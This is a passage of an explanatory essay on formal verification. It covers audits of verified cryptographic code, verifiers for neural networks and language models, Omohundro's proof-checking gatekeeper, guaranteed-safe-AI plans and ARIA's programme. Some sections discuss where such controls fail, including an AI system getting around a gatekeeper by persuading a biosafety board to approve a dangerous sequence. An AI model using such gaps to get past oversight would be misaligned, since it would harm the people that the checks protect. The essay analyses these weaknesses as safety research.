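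According to *OEIS Open* (2026), software translated the encyclopedia's conjectures into Lean for AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* ran newer models on the same 492 statements and settled 147 of them at $50 each, more than three times as many as before. A better prover is also better at finding the flaw in a badly translated problem, so people must compare each translation with the original conjecture before counting either total as conjectures settled.

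Even when the statement is right, the proof may not be the one people think they checked. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) began with a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Harmonic's Aristotle turned into Lean. The mathematicians later noticed that one step of the draft was wrong, which confused them because Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked, so Lean had verified the theorem but not ChatGPT's proof of it.

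### An audit of a verified library

In 2026, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software audited libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which helped Signal with its quantum-resistant handshake. (His articles call the company CE Labs.) *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in code without proofs, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal's quantum-resistant key changes. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

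One of the four involves how ML-KEM expands a number *x* that it has compressed to *d* bits. The program multiplies *x* by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>*d*</sup>, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers round whole-number division down, so programmers usually add half the divisor, here 2<sup>*d*−1</sup>, before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the neighbouring compression function because that function divides by 3,329. With *d* = 4, zero should expand to zero, but the specification gives 1,664 ÷ 16 = 104.

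Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) claims that the specification disagrees with the official standard on every input, for all five values of *d* it lists. This is true for four of them, but for *d* = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero.

The program used the right formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the project's build system accepted that proof without checking it. For the same reason, nobody noticed an error in the encryption specification, which added numbers in two incompatible representations, or a false lemma that 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit. The project's documentation listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified.

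Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports the fourth error, which is in the description of a processor's multiplication instruction. A function that should multiply *x* by *y* squares *x* and ignores *y*. Running every proof would not have exposed this error, because the solver does not use the function's definition. It relies on axioms about how the function behaves, such as that anything times zero is zero.

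Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. That conclusion is too strong as long as the definition stays hidden, because the axioms correctly describe the ordinary multiplication that the processor performs. But if a later proof also used the definition, 3 × 0 would equal both 9 and 0, and the solver could prove anything from that contradiction.

The company had already replied to Kobeissi's first findings. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) explained that libcrux is young and only partly verified, and that bugs usually appear in the unverified parts. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software disclosed the first three specification and proof errors the same day.

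The two sides mean different things by "verified code". None of the four errors made the program compute anything wrong, so Bhargavan's claim holds if "code" means the Rust that people run. But a proof that nobody checks provides no assurance, and customers who relied on the documentation had no way of knowing that a proof had gone unchecked. Bhargavan also reports that in nine years of HACL\*, the developers twice found errors in its specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. Those errors were more dangerous than the rounding mistake, because the code had followed the wrong specification and passed verification.

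Cryspen fixed two faults in its ML-DSA code in March 2026 and now promises, in its *Security Policy*, a public advisory for every release that contains bug fixes. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He reports that the two projects differ a lot in how they document what they have proved and in whether they routinely run the proofs.

### How people test a specification

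Of the usual checks, only human review can notice a requirement nobody wrote down, such as keeping the two Smiths in order. It is worse at catching a plausible wrong number. Reviewers could easily miss that 1,664 is wrong, since the same number is correct in the next function.

Tests are better at finding that kind of slip. If the specification can run as a program, people can give it inputs whose correct answers they know, as Ho and colleagues did for SymCrypt. Expanding zero once would have exposed the rounding error. If the specification is a condition, people can check which example outputs it accepts. For the input 3, 1, 2, the sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list. These tests miss errors in cases the examples leave out, as happened with the data for the smallest version of FrodoKEM.

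Another method is to break the program on purpose and check that the proof fails. This catches specifications that are too weak. DeepMind did this when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code. Software can make thousands of small changes automatically, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a line. If a changed program still has a valid proof, either the change was harmless or the specification is too weak, and a person must decide which. The method is less useful when a specification requires exactly the wrong result. The faulty ML-KEM formula, for example, would have rejected the correct program along with most broken ones.

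Two people can also write specifications separately from the same standard. A prover then tries to show that the two are equivalent, and any input on which they differ reveals a mistake in at least one. This catches mistakes that only one person made but not a misreading they share. Philipp similarly suggests having independent AI agents, which are now cheap to run, each write their own programs and tests from the same standard. But two copies of one model may well misread a sentence in the same way. Philipp also wants standards bodies to publish specifications that a computer can read. Each team would no longer need its own translation, but an error in the official version would reach every product that uses it.

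Finally, people can prove that the assumptions are satisfiable. Suppose the sorting specification applies only to nonempty lists of length zero. No such lists exist, so every program meets the specification. One example that satisfies all the assumptions rules this out.

The tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for its prover lets a developer add an assumption without proof. If that assumption contradicts the program, every later proof in that function succeeds. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) recommends that a solver look for a contradiction before the tool accepts an assumption. This check can't show that an assumption is true of the real machine. For example, seL4's assumption that memory keeps what the kernel wrote is consistent, but Rowhammer violates it.

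### Hidden axioms

A machine-checked proof guarantees nothing if the checker accepts invalid proofs. Proof checkers have had such bugs, including contradictions reported in Agda and a fault in Lean's compiled code that allowed an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A valid proof can also rely on an extra axiom, as happened in CryptoProver's early runs.

Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: logically equivalent statements are equal, an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as the same object. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation, because it could be harmless or it could assume the very theorem being proved.

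*A Kernel-Checked Exclusion Certificate for Erdős Problem 647* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) shows how avoiding extra axioms can limit the range a proof covers. The problem asks whether any number above 24 has a certain property involving counts of divisors. Earlier computer searches had ruled out numbers up to about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but Lean's kernel had not checked the computations. Mian and Siddique had the kernel check everything, including 6,685,922 factorisations, and their proof uses only the three standard axioms. It covers numbers up to 10<sup>9</sup>, about a nine-billionth of the earlier range.

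### A proof that no person can read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's Claude model. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

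People have to read the statement, even if they don't read the proof. Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version more than a year earlier. The statement is that if zeta of *s* is zero, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is one half. It excludes 1 because zeta is infinite there, but a Lean function must return some value for every input.

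Conventions like this are easy to get wrong. On a Lean community forum, someone who had posted an earlier formal version of the hypothesis admitted they hadn't fully understood how Lean handles inputs outside a function's domain. Having a second version for comparison helps. *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, by Gomes and Kontorovich, states the hypothesis using a related function, eta, which has the same zeros as zeta in the region that matters.

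The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, lists the checks they made. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds details of an independent rebuild. Each check addresses a different way in which the result could be wrong:

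| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory reviewed it; Sutherland tried to derive equivalent statements from the proof |
| The files prove some other statement | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | Lean's list shows only the three standard axioms |
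| Code in the files deceives the checker | People exported the bare proof and checked that instead |
| The exported proof is corrupt | A rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes exactly |
| The kernel has a bug | Several separately written kernels accepted the proof |
| Lean's logic is itself contradictory | Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem if set theory is sound |

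The separate kernels are written in different programming languages, and Lean FRO runs a public site where anyone can submit another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in the others. This argument is strong for coding mistakes but weaker for errors in the rules of Lean's logic, which all the kernels share. The proofs about con-leche and con-ron deal with errors of that second kind. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, checked the whole export in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in a little over three.

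After these checks, an error in the proof is very unlikely. The statement is also easier to trust than a typical software specification, because it is short and mathematicians had studied the hypothesis for more than 160 years. By contrast, DeepMind's theorem about Signal depends on 26,000 lines that the project itself produced.

The mathematician Daniel Litt called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said that no human understands it yet. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself doesn't understand all the arguments. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance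 by mathematicians. Understanding the proof matters less for software, whose users mainly need the theorem to be true.

### Errors nobody has found yet

An audit can show that an error exists. If it finds none, its value as evidence depends on how likely the auditor was to notice an error, as with a failed search for attacks.

One way to estimate how many bugs a specification misses is to test it on deliberately broken programs. If it misses a fraction *p* of bugs, the chance that it catches *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Catching 100 out of 100 therefore implies, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses no more than about 3 percent of bugs like the planted ones. Catching two out of two, as in the Signal test, is much weaker evidence.

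Comparing the errors found by two independent reviewers gives another estimate of how many remain in a specification. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, a second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. This assumes that every error is equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers tend to miss the subtle ones, so the true number is probably higher.

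None of the audits described here supports such a calculation. Kobeissi looked where he expected mistakes, so his thirteen findings can't be turned into an error rate for other libraries. HACL\*'s two specification errors in nine years are only the ones somebody noticed. Philipp's two faults were found because FrodoKEM has official test data for every version and SSH has a widely used independent implementation. The same kinds of fault could go unnoticed for years in a company's own protocol, which has neither.

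## Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a program that does a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, also called parameters. Because the whole program is arithmetic, people can prove theorems about it. But a programmer usually has an argument in mind for why a piece of code is correct, and nobody has one for a set of trained weights.

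### Which properties have an exact statement

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign. Researchers most often study local robustness, the property that small changes to the photograph don't change the label. More precisely, the score for "stop sign" stays higher than every other score if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. The adversary class is everyone who can alter all the pixels by up to that amount.

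Other properties cover a range of situations. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers that describe the encounter and scores five possible advisories. One property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that the way is clear.

These properties are all inequalities on the numbers that go into the network and the numbers that come out. They guarantee less than their names suggest. For example, a network that labels every picture "stop sign" is perfectly robust. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes in pixel values, while real changes to a scene come from rain, fog or people.

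"Does nothing harmful" can't be stated in a comparable way, because harm depends on facts that are in neither the input nor the output. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for an adult and dangerous for a small child, but if the user doesn't say who is ill, the network performs the same computation in both cases. The workshop's participants agreed that harm depends on context. They gave the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

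*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying language models, acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. A proof about harmfulness therefore has to rely on an automatic test, such as a search for forbidden words or a second network that rates each answer, and it shows only that the answers pass that test.

### How a verifier computes bounds

Even an exact property can be hard to prove. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which takes a range for each input and works out a range for the output. Omohundro illustrates its weakness with the function *x* − *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. The method calculates the smallest result as 0 − 1 and the largest as 1 − 0, so it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. This range is correct but useless, because the method treats the two *x*'s as if they could vary separately.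 In a network, thousands of units depend on the same inputs, so this error grows from layer to layer.

One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. With 100 pieces, each is 0.01 wide, and the method gives a range of −0.01 to 0.01 on every piece. This works well for one input, but cutting each of *d* inputs into 100 pieces produces 100<sup>*d*</sup> boxes. That is 10 billion for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and 10<sup>1568</sup> for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

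A better remedy is to track how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic shows only that each term lies between 0 and 1, so its upper limit for the sum is 2 and the proof fails. Instead, we can bound each term from above with a straight line. In this range, ReLU(*x*) is never more than (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. When we add the two lines, *x* cancels out and leaves an upper limit of 1, which is the true maximum.

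If the straight-line bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem at a unit into two cases, one where the unit's total is positive and one where it is negative. ReLU is exactly a straight line in each case. Splitting at *n* units can produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there could be about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> cases, but in practice the bounds settle most cases without a split.

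In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, so probably no method can avoid this growth altogether. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "*x* or *y* or *z*" equals 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*). A second formula, *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), is zero only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1, so a property that requires it to be zero rules out values in between. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

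### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. A tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find a counterexample. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It did as follows on six of the benchmarks:

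| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per case | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice stays within stated limits for a range of encounters | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to some or all pixels | At most 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | Up to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
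| Vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Up to 1.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label survives rewording | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |

These counts don't show what share of ordinary images a tool can handle, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases. For the transformers, they also removed almost every case with a known counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but always answering "proved" would earn nearly the same score. The organisers also penalised some of ACT's answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 reported proofs need independent confirmation.

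VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved every property set for it. But the same tool failed on more than a third of the cases for transformers about 1,800 times smaller, so size is not the only obstacle. When the changes to an image are small enough, most ReLU units stay on or stay off, and even a huge network is almost linear. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, also multiplies together numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly.

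Language models are also far larger. Wadhwa and colleagues worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times the size of VGG16 and nearly a million times the size of the transformers in the competition. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

The NP-completeness result, by contrast, was a poor predictor of how the tools performed in the competition. Four tools solved every instance in a benchmark of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 variables.

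#### What a verified network costs in accuracy

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ordinary networks correctly label more than 95 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network in the competition, trained for verification, gets 83.5 percent right. α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer stays right under changes of up to 2/255 for 66 percent of the images. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57 and 35 percent.

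The proof may also cover only a small part of the system. One of the sentence classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A much larger language model, which the proof does not cover, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the 4,000-parameter classifier then labels that list. The verifier checks every list inside a box drawn around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. Many of the 662 counterexamples may be lists that no real sentence produces, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

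#### Whether to believe the verifier

A tool that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on it, but a tool can report that it has proved a property without supplying the proof. Trusting that result means trusting the whole verifier, whereas a small kernel checks a proof in Lean. The organisers penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track. Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by AI, came second without a penalty. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

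Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a case close to the limit can pass or fail depending on the software. One of Omohundro's critics offered to bet that differences between graphics processors and number formats would defeat proofs of this kind. Omohundro replied that a proof can use intervals wide enough to contain every possible result. This is right in principle, but wider intervals at every layer make the *x* − *x* problem worse.

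### What people have proved about language models

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and verifiers can study small changes to those numbers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. On the version with 355 million parameters, their method certified about 41 percent of cases and took roughly 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in about 91 percent of cases, so the method probably failed to prove many true statements.

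The largest changes they verify are 0.002, which they put at no more than 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the verified region contains no other text. For results that span several layers, they estimate one source of error from samples and add a safety margin. They call these results sound, but that estimate could be too low, so the results are not strict proofs.

Wadhwa and colleagues can handle much larger models because they run the network instead of reasoning about its weights. Their tool, BEAVER, starts from one prompt and builds a tree of possible responses, using the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. It always extends the most probable unfinished response, and an automatic test accepts or rejects each complete one. Suppose the accepted responses so far have a total probability of 0.60, the rejected ones 0.05, and the unfinished ones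 0.35. The chance that the model gives an acceptable response must then be between 0.60 and 0.95, however the unfinished ones turn out.

BEAVER is much better at proving that a prompt is risky than that it is safe. It only has to find enough bad responses to prove risk, but to prove that at least 99 percent of responses are acceptable, it has to examine responses that account for nearly all the probability. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, the most likely response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so BEAVER would need to examine more than 37,000 responses, and probably far more.

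Each result also covers only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> prompts of 20 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results by sampling prompts, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof about every prompt. Across five models and three tests (for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language), they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts they sampled from were risky.

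### Short proofs from an understanding of the network

A proof that uses no knowledge of how a network works has to cover everything the network might do. If people know which method the network has learned, they may be able to write a much shorter proof. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such methods by studying a network's inner workings.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

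The network gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can follow these two steps, first bounding how much more weight the largest number gets than the other numbers, and then bounding how much the others can disturb the copying. One such proof takes on the order of 64<sup>3</sup> steps, or about 260,000. Its guarantee is weaker because it uses worst-case bounds for whatever it doesn't examine in detail.

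Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle they identified is that the weights contain many small irregularities that the explanation leaves out, and the proof has to cover the case where all of them do as much damage as possible at once. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers applied the approach to a layer that helps a small network do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Both tasks have an exact right answer, so neither project had to deal with a missing specification.

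Interpretability findings can also be less reliable than they look. Earlier researchers had identified two components of GPT-2 as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. Under changes of 0.0005, they could certify that the first component kept its main focus in all 60 sentences, but they could certify this for the second in only one. Even without these changes, the second showed the expected behaviour in only 36 sentences. A missing certificate doesn't prove that the behaviour changes, but a proof that relied on the second component would rest on weak evidence.

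### Extracting a program

The other way to use what a network has learned is to turn it into ordinary code, and in 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues described a method that does this automatically. One of their networks adds binary numbers digit by digit, so it has to remember whether to carry a 1. It stores this as a list of decimals, and after training these lists form two tight clusters, one for "carry" and one for "no carry". The method replaces each cluster with a whole number, records how each new pair of digits changes that number, and searches for a short formula that fits. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 small tasks.

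A property proved for the extracted program may not hold for the network, because the two may disagree on some input that nobody tried. Users can avoid this problem by running the program instead of the network, which then needs no more trust than any other source of ideas. But they lose every ability that the program doesn't reproduce.

People already knew a short program for binary addition, but it is much less clear that one exists for recognising a pedestrian or translating a novel. Extracted code with billions of unexplained numbers in it would be as hard to verify as the network. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates types of transformer to simpler machines whose abilities mathematicians understand well, so that theorems about those machines could be used to predict what the transformers can and can't do.

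### Checking the output instead

Omohundro's gatekeeper is proof-carrying code with an AI system as the supplier. It avoids all these difficulties because it requires a proof only about the program, control policy or simple network that the AI delivers, not about the AI's own network. Omohundro argues that a system that can't supply this proof should not act in a dangerous setting.

The vericoding results and the larger projects show that AI systems can already deliver some programs on these terms. The competition suggests that they could deliver small networks too. One benchmark combines control networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters with a description of the machine they control. The property to prove is that a machine starting anywhere in its safe region never leaves that region. α,β-CROWN proved this in six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples in the other six. A large AI system could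 train a controller of this size, and a verifier could accept or reject the controller without examining the large system.

Omohundro expects many of the requirements to be simple and reusable. For example, no program should have buffer overflows or endless loops, or expose private information. He thinks coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that people can refine them later.

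The main objection is that many useful tasks have no such specification. A gatekeeper could require a proof that a chatbot's reply contains no passport number, but "this reply doesn't mislead the reader" can't be stated as a theorem. Advice has the same problem because its quality depends on who receives it. In open-ended research, a proof checker can confirm a theorem, but it can't confirm that a hypothesis is worth testing or that a summary of the evidence leaves out nothing important. *Science of Safe AI* describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for robots and control systems.

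Omohundro's proposal doesn't need a specification for these tasks if they can't cause serious harm on their own. That is plausible when causing harm would require using a machine that requires a proof, such as his DNA synthesiser with its list of approved sequences, but less plausible when an AI system could cause harm by influencing a person. A gatekeeper can either block the system's advice or let it through without a proof. If that advice persuades the biosafety board to approve a dangerous sequence, the synthesiser will make the sequence, and the proof that it makes only approved sequences will still be valid.

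## Arguments over machines, biology and society

Omohundro's DNA synthesiser makes only sequences on an approved list. Its designers must verify the software and also show that nobody can open the casing and bypass the check, which is a claim about a physical object. A biosafety board must use biology and human judgement to decide which sequences belong on the list. Few systems of this kind have been finished, so the evidence is mostly argument, with some early demonstrations.

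### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan for guarantees that cover more than software. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Their plan has three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's output will affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails. Proving that a machine makes nothing outside an approved list requires only a description of the machine, while proving that nothing it makes causes disease also requires a description of the human body.

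Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked:

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law; 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
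| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proof, or a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, but short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give what they call strong guarantees. A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade for another. For example, a flawless proof about a simulator that nobody understands shows only that the AI system behaves well in that simulator.

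The world model doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *ε* is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 90 percent after 100 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000. Somebody also has to find a trustworthy value for *ε*, which the proof can't supply. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the two disagree, a simpler backup system takes over.

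People are especially hard to predict, so the plan allows a model to list everything a person might do without assigning each action a probability. A proof about an automatic door can cover every way of walking through it, just as a security proof covers every attack. This approach works less well for advice, because almost any advice could harm some possible listener.

Critics say that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems can exist, accurate models of the world must be possible too. But the defender's model has to be right about every route to an attacker's goal, while the attacker needs to predict only one and can often try again after a failure.

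They also point out that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that anyone can make the model accurate enough.

### ARIA's programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to put these ideas into practice, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's director, published the first version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI* in February 2024. ARIA (2024) divided the work into three areas and opened with a £3.5 million call for proposals. The first area covers building the modelling and proof tools, the second covers developing the machine learning, and the third covers applying the results to problems such as running energy networks and clinical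 trials.

By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area, which was to receive £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive without ARIA's help.

Programme director Ammann published the second version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the tools, including a common language for systems that mix software, physical motion and chance, a store in which many AI agents can build proofs in parallel, and ways for people to audit specifications. The first version was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, so the programme aims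 instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million fund for this work. Teams will build verified components in eight-week cycles, and an independent red team will attack each cycle's output. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building components. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose communications have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

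The results so far are preliminary, and none is yet a guarantee about a working physical system. In early December 2026, ARIA had not yet announced which cybersecurity teams it had chosen. ARIA reports that one applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA also says the theory teams are working towards a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages.

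ARIA said it changed the plan because AI was progressing quickly and results were needed sooner, and Dalrymple noted that feedback comes faster in information technology. The change therefore doesn't show that physical guarantees are impossible. But the programme ends in 2027, so it will probably produce much more evidence about software than about machines or biology.

### Dickson's case against physical guarantees

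In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the main AI threats any time soon. His first argument was that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but that check didn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

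Biology is harder still. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate it inside a complete human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which the researchers chose to make the simulation feasible.

A simulation also needs a starting point, and nobody can measure a body in that much detail. Google's researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote, where they write that even with perfect physics, nobody can tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

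Dickson also accused the proposals' supporters of mistaking estimates for guarantees. Engineers can estimate how often a drone will crash, usually from past crashes, but no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash.

Finally, he asked how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Anyone can recheck the proof, but few people can tell whether the factory added a hidden circuit. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys when tampered with, and trustworthy records of how each part was made. Both would help once a machine is in use, but somebody still has to establish that the first record is true. Ammann's plan lists this as an open problem.

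Dickson went too far in claiming that no engineered system had a guarantee at all like the ones proposed. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Their proof covers how the aircraft move as well as the computer's advice. But it assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, which supports Dickson's more moderate point. The proof covers only part of the problem, and the researchers used simulations to study many of the issues it exposed.

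### From the laws of physics to freezing water

Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete account of everyday matter, citing Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything people ordinarily experience. The known laws hold up to energies of at least 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. If this is right, the behavior of locks, viruses and brains does not depend on undiscovered laws.

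One critic answered that almost nobody can calculate what these laws imply for ordinary objects. A highly educated person who knew only the fundamental equations, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out how it freezes under pressure, including that it can form a dense crystal called ice VII. Scientists move from atoms to materials by using approximations that suit one problem at a time, and they need experiments to choose the right ones.

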